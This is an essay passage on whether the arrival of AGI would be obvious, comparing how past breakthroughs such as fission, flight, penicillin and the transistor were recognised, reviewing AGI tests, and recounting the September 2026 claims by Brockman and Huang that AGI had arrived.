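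The theory that would best support the uniqueness claim would also make AGI much easier to recognise. If engineers could calculate a system's abilities from its design, they could work out when a new system would cross whatever line people had chosen. At present they have to build a system and test it, and they may not think of the right test. The lack of such a theory therefore weakens both the uniqueness claim and the claim that AGI's arrival would be obvious.

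### How both sides use history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history than on technical facts. They divide the participants into transformationalists and sceptics, who disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, whether people could tell if it were, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

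Many transformationalists base their confidence on the past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, in an S-curve. But he thinks each new technology builds on the last, so that progress as a whole is exponential, and he traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole may be one large S-curve that has not yet levelled off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data cannot easily show which of them is right.

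Extrapolating past growth and fitting S-curves have both produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal production, expected the rate of progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%.

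Anyone who expects AGI because of a long historical trend cannot also claim that history is no guide to it. This is awkward for the uniqueness claim because such trends are among the best-known reasons for expecting AGI. A transformationalist could reply that the trend will continue until AGI arrives and then stop being a useful guide. Yudkowsky's view of Moore's law is similar, and it is consistent because he identifies the cause of the trend that would change.

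Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have a heavier burden of argument, because they must show that machine intelligence is possible, that history's long-term patterns will continue and that progress will stay exponential. But the transformationalists don't need to show all of this, since someone might expect AGI because of what AI systems have done in the past two years, without any opinion about the long-term patterns of history. New results can also settle some of the questions. For example, Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that learning from humans will not produce better-than-human performance, and AI has since proved theorems that no person had proved. Fisher and Severini were right, though, that people might be unable to agree on whether machine intelligence had been achieved.

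### Three strengths of the uniqueness claim

People who say AGI is unlike anything before it may mean that no analogy applies to it, that some analogies fail for specific reasons, or only that analogies deserve less weight than usual.

The mildest of these is easy to accept and has modest effects. Suppose that nine in ten general-purpose technologies took more than twenty years to spread. A forecaster who is sure that AGI belongs with general-purpose technologies would give it a 90% chance of taking that long. Another forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it belongs with them. If it doesn't, this forecaster has no idea what to expect, and so gives slow diffusion a 50% chance. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, so slow diffusion remains the more likely outcome.

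Explaining why a particular analogy fails is much more useful than a general appeal to novelty, because a specific objection can turn out to be wrong or out of date, as Martin and Halina's point about money did. For example, one objection to the comparison with electricity is that AGI could help managers to reorganise. People can test this by watching whether businesses that use AI agents reorganise faster. A defender can repeat a general appeal to novelty whenever a historical comparison leads to an unwelcome conclusion.

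The claim that no analogy bears on AGI is hard to state without using one. People define AGI by comparing it with human beings, and describe its parts with words such as "learning" and "memory". Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, lists 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, an alien, a new kind of electricity and a strategic asset like nuclear weapons. Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable when someone uses a metaphor to explain an idea, but an inference drawn from a metaphor can be wrong.

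Metaphors also influence people who think they are only using them as descriptions. Maas cites a 2011 study in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus were more likely to recommend policies like those used in public health, although most still preferred law enforcement. People who try to discuss AGI without analogies may therefore keep using them without noticing.

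In its strongest form, the claim that AGI is unique has a worse problem for anyone who also thinks that AGI would be obvious, because it rules out all the historical support for that view. The atomic bomb, Deep Blue's victory and other events that people recognised at once would not count as evidence. Neither would the general rule that people notice very large changes, since it is drawn from past changes. This does not show that AGI would be hard to recognise, because the claim also rules out electricity and every other example of slow recognition. Anyone who holds both views would have to argue entirely from what an AGI could do, and would still need some reason to think that people would interpret it correctly.

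Anyone who accepts the analogy to the atomic bomb but rejects the one to electricity has given up the claim that no analogy bears on AGI. They would also have to show that AGI will have an agreed test, as the bomb did.

History could also be informative about recognition even if AGI itself were completely new, because the people who would have to recognise it would have the same habits of argument, commercial interests and reluctance to change their minds as the people who judged earlier inventions. If these caused the earlier delays, the cause would still be present and the inference would pass Hesse's test. The best reply is that an AGI, unlike any earlier invention, could explain itself, answer objections and demonstrate its abilities on request. That might shorten the argument considerably, although people might distrust a machine that argued for its own intelligence.

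## How past breakthroughs were recognised

If people's habits and interests delayed the recognition of earlier inventions, the delay should be visible in four dates for each invention: when its inventors first achieved it, when they knew what they had done, when other experts agreed, and when the public found out. Long gaps between the achievement and the experts' agreement would support the claim that breakthroughs are recognised only in hindsight, while short gaps would support the claim that they are obvious at the time.

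### Fission and the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens of how people reacted to the discovery, shows that he was speaking only of the methods and knowledge of the time. People nonetheless often quote the remark to show that experts cannot see a breakthrough coming. Reporters tended to leave out his qualification, and it is missing from the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), which ran under the heading "A theory exploded".

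Rutherford was right about those methods, as a post on the physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, and even fast protons hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Firing them therefore used far more energy than the collisions released. Rutherford did not foresee that physicists would discover a completely different process.

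Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 without knowing it. They fired neutrons at the uranium and detected new kinds of radioactivity, which seemed to come from elements heavier than uranium. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next four years trying to identify as many as sixteen radioactive sources, and attributed ten of them to new heavy elements. Ida Noddack, a German chemist, suggested in 1934 that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element only a little over half as heavy as uranium, where they had expected radium. Even then, they said that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

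Physicists very quickly accepted that nuclear fission was real once somebody had interpreted the evidence correctly. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas 1938 that the uranium nucleus had split, and Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January 1939. A team at Columbia University detected them on 25 January, and two more American laboratories followed on 28 January. By then the story was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. Badash and colleagues describe how the physicist Luis Alvarez read the news during a haircut in California and ran out before the barber had finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer at first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. Physicists had little to argue about because any laboratory with a neutron source and a suitable detector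 could repeat the experiment.

Scientists argued for much longer about whether anyone could build a bomb. In April 1939 Niels Bohr thought it would take a country's entire effort. The British government's chief scientific adviser thought it could not be done, while a science writer at the New York Times told readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, but some scientists on the Manhattan Project still expected the first test to fail.

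That test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The people who ran it knew the result at once, but the army had prepared false press releases to hide it, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. One local newspaper repeated the army's story that an ammunition store had exploded. Another paper later admitted its mistake in an article that Business Insider quotes: "This was the story of the half-century, and newsmen didn't know it." Local people had seen or heard the explosion but had no reason to doubt the official account.

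The public learned of the bomb three weeks later, after the attack on Hiroshima. The British were then holding ten German nuclear scientists, including Hahn, at a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recording them. The scientists first thought the news was a bluff to make Japan surrender, according to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. They accepted it after hearing the official announcement. Some of the world's best-qualified people had doubted a report of an event that was unmistakable to anyone who saw it.

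### Flight, the telegraph and the transistor

Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest lasted 59 seconds, and five local people watched. Their telegram home gave the time as 57 seconds, and a journalist in Dayton reportedly replied that 57 minutes might have been news. The brothers invited reporters to watch a flight the following May, but the aeroplane barely left the ground. A magazine for beekeepers published the first eyewitness account of a later, much better flight.

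By October 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles in 39 minutes. They stopped flying for the next two and a half years because they feared that rivals would copy the machine before anyone bought it. In January 1906 the editors of Scientific American doubted the flights, partly because they thought American reporters would have found out about anything so sensational. They changed their minds later that year, after writing to witnesses. Many French enthusiasts remained sceptical until 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans. He could bank and turn far better than any European pilot, and one of the leading sceptics publicly apologised.

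Experts therefore took between two and five years to agree that the Wrights had flown. Most of the doubters had never seen the aeroplane, and they had good reason to distrust reports, since other inventors had falsely claimed to fly. Those who saw it at Le Mans were convinced the same day, so the delay does not show that people need hindsight to recognise flight.

By contrast, people celebrated the first transatlantic telegraph cable in the streets, even though it was slower than a ship for long messages. A British and American company finished laying the cable between Ireland and Newfoundland in early August 1858. Fireworks at the celebrations in New York set fire to the roof of City Hall. The fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, while the cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, as Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). At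 that rate of about six words an hour, a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words.

The cable stopped working within weeks, partly because the engineers had disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables. Some writers then suggested that it had been a hoax. Lasting service began only in 1866, with another cable. The public had recognised the breakthrough before it was of much use.

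The inventors of the transistor also knew at once what they had. In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain used a piece of germanium to amplify an electrical signal at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T. They showed the device to their managers a week later. The company kept it secret for six months while it prepared patents, then demonstrated it at a press conference on 30 June 1948. The New York Times reported it in a few paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news.

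Journalists noticed the transistor but missed its importance. Engineers accepted that it worked because they could measure the amplification. Most people first came across transistors in the hearing aids and portable radios of the 1950s. Nobody in 1948 could have known that later versions would make personal computers possible.

### Penicillin and the Industrial Revolution

Alexander Fleming noticed in September 1928 that a mould had killed the bacteria around it, and he published the finding the following year. He named the active substance penicillin. It was unstable and hard to purify, and he came to think it was useful mainly for surface infections and laboratory work. In May 1940 Howard Florey's team at Oxford infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

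The first patient whose infection the Oxford team treated with penicillin, a policeman, improved for several days in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out. Penicillin became famous in Britain in August 1942, when The Times discussed it in an editorial, and it was in large-scale use by 1944. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, attributes a ten-year delay in its development largely to scepticism and disagreement about its properties.

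Whether people recognised penicillin late depends on what counts as the breakthrough. Experts took more than ten years to appreciate the substance, but nobody had a medicine that could cure people until the 1940s, and doctors accepted it within two or three years. No further historical fact would settle which of these was the breakthrough, and the date of AGI depends on its definition in the same way.

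The Industrial Revolution is the best example of a breakthrough recognised in hindsight. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first entered commercial use. Smith's best-known example of productivity was a workshop where people made pins by hand, and he mentioned steam engines only in passing. A French diplomat wrote of an industrial revolution in 1799, and Friedrich Engels used the phrase about England in 1845. It became standard in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884, about a century after the changes they described.

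Even with hindsight, historians have put the beginning of the Industrial Revolution anywhere from the early eighteenth century to the 1780s. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British growth before 1830 had been much slower than earlier scholars thought, which made the start look even more gradual. People at the time noticed parts of the change. The Luddites, who were breaking textile machines by 1811, knew that machinery was affecting their work, but they had no reason to think of it as the start of a new era in world history.

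### Where the delays came from

These are the dates for all the cases. Those for the agreement of experts involve the most judgement.

| Case | First achieved | Builders knew | Experts agreed | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1934 | December 1938 to January 1939 | January 1939 | 28 January 1939 |
| Atomic bomb | 16 July 1945 | Same day | August 1945 | 6 August 1945 |
| Powered flight | 17 December 1903 | Same day | 1906 to August 1908 | August 1908 |
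| Transatlantic telegraph | August 1858 | At once | August 1858; lasting service from 1866 | August 1858 |
| Penicillin | 1928 as a substance, 1940 as a treatment in mice | 1940 | About 1941 to 1943 | August 1942 |
| Transistor | December 1947 | At once | Summer 1948 | July 1948, with little interest |
| Industrial Revolution | From about 1760 | Nobody knew | 1880s, with the date still disputed | 1880s |

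The builders of the atomic bomb, the aeroplane, the telegraph and the transistor knew immediately what they had done, so it is not a general rule that people recognise great breakthroughs only long afterwards. Other people took longer, mainly because the builders kept the evidence from them. When experts saw a good demonstration, they usually accepted the achievement within days or weeks.

Other delays occurred because people misunderstood the available evidence, as with fission from 1934 to 1938, penicillin in the 1930s and, on a much larger scale, the Industrial Revolution. These cases give more support to the hindsight claim, because no announcement would have helped. The delays varied greatly, however. Experiments ended the first two, but no experiment could have shown Adam Smith that the industrial era had begun.

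Seven cases are too few to show how common each kind of delay is, and famous inventions may be a misleading sample. People remember the Wrights partly because it is surprising that anyone doubted them. False breakthroughs are also easy to forget. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Newspapers around the world reported it, but within a few months most physicists had rejected the claim because other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Quick public excitement is therefore poor evidence that a threshold has been crossed, unless other people can check the claim.

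### How AI Impacts measures sudden progress

An invention might be easier to recognise if it improved suddenly on everything before it. AI Impacts searched history for such jumps, which it calls discontinuities. It collected about ninety suggestions from friends, online forums and people who responded to a cash reward, and looked for data to test them. Grace, who led the work, reported on 37 trends, though the summary figures count 38.

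AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce it, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. It usually assumes a trend is either linear, with the same amount added every year, or exponential, with the same percentage added.

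The ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraphs of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and a new superconductor in 1987. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the 1858 telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of short messages.

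Explosives show how much the result depends on the assumed trend. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same work as one kilogram of that explosive. The best figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons.

Relative effectiveness had risen from 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years. If it had kept rising linearly, by 0.0015 a year, it would have taken about 3 million years to go from 2 to 4,500. If it had instead kept doubling every 500 years, the same 2,250-fold increase would have taken about 11.1 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years.

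AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a figure of about 7,000 years, also on an exponential trend. The figure differs because the group used data on particular explosives, starting with early gunpowder, rather than these round numbers. It calculated that other reasonable trends would also give more than 3,000 years. The jump is enormous on any of these assumptions, so its exact size hardly matters.

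The same bomb did not sharply lower the cost of explosive power, so someone who had followed only that cost might have seen nothing unusual in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that making another early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, against about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a similar conclusion about manufacturing costs during the war, but puts nuclear weapons well ahead by 1950.

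### Sudden progress and recognition

AI Impacts did not study how quickly people recognised its ten events, and a large discontinuity is a poor guide to recognition. The Wrights' first flight produced no large jump in travel speed. Grace calculates that even if their aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, at 30 miles an hour it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The jump came in 1919, sixteen years after the invention, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing at about four times the speed of the best liner.

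Penicillin and the printing press are among the most celebrated inventions in history. Yet penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases it treated best. Deaths were already falling, and doctors already had an unpleasant but effective drug. The printing press did not produce a robust jump in book production either, though the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

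A technology can also improve steadily and still have a famous event with an exact date. AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Those ratings did not include Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, but its defeat of Kasparov in 1997 was still a clear event in a period of steady improvement. People recognised it because chess has agreed rules and the match was public.

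A discontinuity, or sudden jump, may still be a useful warning that faster progress will follow. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these it coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### How common are jumps?

About 32% of the trends that AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust discontinuity. This isn't an estimate of how many technologies develop suddenly, because the researchers were looking for jumps and chose cases that people had suggested as examples. They also needed good data, which exists for only some technologies. Grace describes the figure as at best an upper limit.

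The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were not looking for discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities, or 24% of the list, seemed big. Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12, or four technologies (8% of the list), would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter rules.

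Sempere's sample is broader, but the judgements are less reliable. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere marked seven of those as big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found a discontinuity in only three. Someone interested in sudden change may be inclined to see it. The list also mixes wide fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and a wide field is more likely to contain a jump. Together, the two studies suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

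Sempere thought the chance of a large, robust discontinuity was higher for AI, at about 30%, but did not derive this estimate from the sample. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that AGI is especially likely to involve a jump and finds them unconvincing, though not decisively so.

Critics object that this line of research can be used to explain away any surprise. There are so many ways to measure a technology that somebody can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly. Even after a sudden takeover by AI, an economist could still draw a graph in which each version was only slightly better than the one before. The atomic bomb was a sudden change for the people of Hiroshima, whatever happened to the price of explosives. European and American shipyards improved steamships over decades, but the ships were a sudden change for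 Japan when an American squadron arrived in Edo Bay in 1853.

In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts suggests that smooth measures are useful because people can extrapolate them and so avoid surprises. This is a good reason to look for such measures, but only if people choose them beforehand, because a measure found afterwards could not have warned anyone. Recognition depends on what observers were watching at the time. If officials follow an AI measure that rises smoothly while abilities they care about appear suddenly, they will be surprised, even if someone produces a better graph ten years later.

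### First versions are usually terrible

The clearest pattern Korzekwa noticed in the inventions AI Impacts had studied is that the first version of a technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown, who made the first nonstop transatlantic flight, took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

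Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors who want to show that something is possible ignore everything that would make it practical. Alcock and Brown needed range, so they could use a bomber that no longer carried bombs. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his competitors were trying designs that were more useful but harder to build.

The main exception is the atomic bomb, whose first version was already devastating. The Manhattan Project had very little uranium-235 or plutonium and needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, so its scientists solved many practical problems before their first test. Korzekwa suggests that with more time and material, they would probably have built a crude device first, perhaps one too heavy for any aeroplane to carry. The bomb's suddenness therefore came from the way people developed it as well as from physics.

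Another of Korzekwa's patterns is that new technologies improve quickly after their first version. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser and about every six months for fifteen years after it. Experts also tend to disagree about which methods will work until somebody succeeds. If AI fits these patterns, important new abilities will first appear in poor systems while experts are still arguing about whether they are possible, and much better systems will soon follow.

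Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically and gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. The inventions came largely from AI Impacts' search for discontinuities, so they tend to be technologies with an identifiable first version. Computers and guns improved through many small steps, and AGI might do the same.

A poor first version does not always delay recognition. The 1858 telegraph was almost useless, but people judged it by whether it worked at all, and everybody knew that it had carried a message. A machine that flew for 59 seconds likewise counted as an aeroplane once people believed the report. But an AGI would have to work well to count as one. If the first were slow, expensive and prone to strange mistakes, many observers could reasonably say that it did not yet qualify. By the time it had improved enough to convince them, people would disagree about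 when the first AGI had arrived.

### Which features AGI would share

People recognised a breakthrough most quickly when one public demonstration could establish it. Wilbur Wright's flight at Le Mans lasted less than two minutes, but it convinced people because everyone already agreed what flying was and could see that he was doing it. No single event could establish AGI in this way, since even the Navier–Stokes proof demonstrated only mathematical ability.

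AGI could, however, be easy to test repeatedly. Physicists agreed about fission within weeks because several laboratories could reproduce it, and they rejected room-temperature fusion because laboratories could not reproduce it. If a company released an AGI, millions of people could test it on the first day. They would probably agree quickly about particular abilities, such as whether it could write a working program. If the company kept it secret, the closest comparison would be the years when the Wrights refused to fly in public.

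Physical thresholds also made recognition easier. A uranium nucleus releases about 2.5 neutrons when it splits, and some of these may split other nuclei. Suppose a million nuclei split, and each causes 0.99 further splits on average. After 1,000 rounds, only about 43 nuclei will be splitting. If each causes 1.01, there will be about 21 billion. A tiny change in the material determines whether the reaction dies out or grows, so nobody has to decide where the threshold lies. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace notes that Yudkowsky had this threshold in mind when comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and that it is separate from the jump in explosive power.

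Nobody knows of a similar threshold for general ability. Recursive self-improvement might have one, if each improvement an AI made to itself led on average to more than one further improvement of the same size. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a system could improve itself without being AGI, so runaway improvement and AGI might not arrive at the same time.

AGI might instead resemble the aeroplane, which improved steadily until it suddenly became useful for crossing the Atlantic. An AI agent that can complete 80% of a job may still need supervision. A small improvement might then allow it to work alone, and people in that occupation would notice. But the Atlantic crossing was a single threshold, whereas jobs differ greatly in length and difficulty, so AI would pass many such thresholds at different times.

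Immediate use helped people recognise the importance of the atomic bomb, because Hiroshima convinced those who had not seen the test. Penicillin became famous as soon as it began to save patients whom doctors had expected to die. An AGI could be in use within hours of its release, since it would run on existing computers. Rapid use is probably the feature of the bomb that an AGI would come closest to sharing, although a new user would learn much less about an AGI from a first task than observers learned about the bomb from the first explosion.

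## Tests of AGI and the declarations of September 2026

New users would learn little about an AGI from a single task, so researchers have tried to define in advance what such a system must be able to do. They had published many tests by September 2026, when Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

### Tests proposed in advance

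Alan Turing proposed the most famous test in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the test with 284 participants. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

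Few people concluded that AGI had arrived. By then the public had been using chatbots for more than two years, and knew how well they talked and what they got wrong. The experiment also gave a reason to distrust the test, because the instruction to play a character had doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more intelligent. Without that instruction, it passed for human only 36% of the time.

Later tests try to cover more of what people can do. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published *Levels of AGI*, which defines several levels instead of a single threshold. They rate a system's performance and its generality separately. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. They put the chatbots of 2023 at a lower level, "emerging" AGI, which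 is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Under this scheme, people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may only be thinking of different levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes a list of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence and groups them into ten areas, such as mathematics, vision and memory, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, a figure also reported by Fortune (2026). GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

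Adding up the scores from each area can mislead. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would be like a colleague who forgot everything overnight. The total is most useful near the top of the scale, where high scores in other areas can no longer make up for a missing ability.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, helped write that definition. In December 2024, he had agreed on a different test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Marcus bet that no AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list. Some tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning almost any new video game within hours. Others include writing 10,000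 lines of code without a bug, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

A contributor to gleem's thread counts four of the ten tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as at the limits of the most able people. By that count, a system that did eight would have to do at least two of the hardest four. Almost no human could pass, so failing the test is weak evidence that a system falls short of a well-educated adult. Passing it would be very strong evidence of general ability.

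### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a declaration of AGI could also have had legal consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but not to AGI. *Why there is no AGI* explains that OpenAI's board alone could decide that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

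The two companies tried to make the condition more precise. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed the year before to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence. But this definition might include a narrow program that discovered profitable drugs, and it would exclude a highly intelligent system that its owner gave away.

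In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Their announcement did not name the experts or give the criteria they would use. The panel never had to decide, because on 27 April 2026 the companies removed the clause and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032.

They may have done so for purely commercial reasons, since both could plan better around a date than around a dispute over AGI. The change removed the only formal procedure that would have required outside experts to rule on a claim of AGI, four months before OpenAI's president made one. It does not show that the experts would have disagreed.

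### Earlier claims that AGI had arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had already made such a declaration before Brockman, in an October 2023 essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that their main reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train a model to predict the next word, but predicting words well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. People are different, since some patients who lose language through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics.

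In the essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected that people would look back decades later and see the models of 2023 as the first AGIs, much as they now see ENIAC, a machine from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They thus claimed to recognise AGI at the time while predicting that most other people would recognise it only in hindsight.

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought the model was AGI. He was impatient with benchmarks, and said that perhaps people know AGI when they see it, and that he had seen it. He told readers to ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Many people who tried the model did not think it was AGI. Cowen did not expect much to change immediately, because he thought people would take a long time to learn to use AGI well.

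### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, its largest training run so far. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman said that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman ended the briefing by saying “Welcome to the AGI era.”

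Brockman's other remarks that day varied in confidence. He said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (from a report quoted by Siegler, 2026, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

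Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been franker about the uncertainty in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that people at OpenAI had originally expected a point that everyone would agree was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all." He thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI at around that time, perhaps with the previous model, Astra or the next one. He had therefore already given up the claim that AGI's arrival would be obvious when he announced AGI.

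The interviewer suggested that real AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its developers have trained it. Current models mostly manage without this by writing notes and reading them later. Brockman thought the method of remembering was a detail, as long as the system could learn from people and adapt to their needs. Someone who defines AGI by its inner workings could accept everything he said about Astra's behaviour and still deny that Astra was AGI.

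OpenAI as a company was more careful. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "a new generation of intelligence" and listed its benchmark results, but did not use the term AGI. The company's official account did not use it either, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Sam Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Yet Siegler notes that Altman, like Brockman, was already suggesting that people would look back on this as the moment AGI arrived.

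On 6 September Huang wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre, who had called the town of Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's post had more than 10 million views by the next morning. On the same day OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

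Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. In March, Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had arrived, defining it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. He did not mention that standard in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

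When American stock markets reopened on 8 September, Nvidia's shares fell by 2% and those of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose by 15%. Luria attributed the moves to Astra, which he said had given OpenAI the leading model for the first time in about a year. If he is right, investors were responding to a change in competition between AI companies and would have reacted in much the same way if nobody had mentioned AGI.

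### The replies

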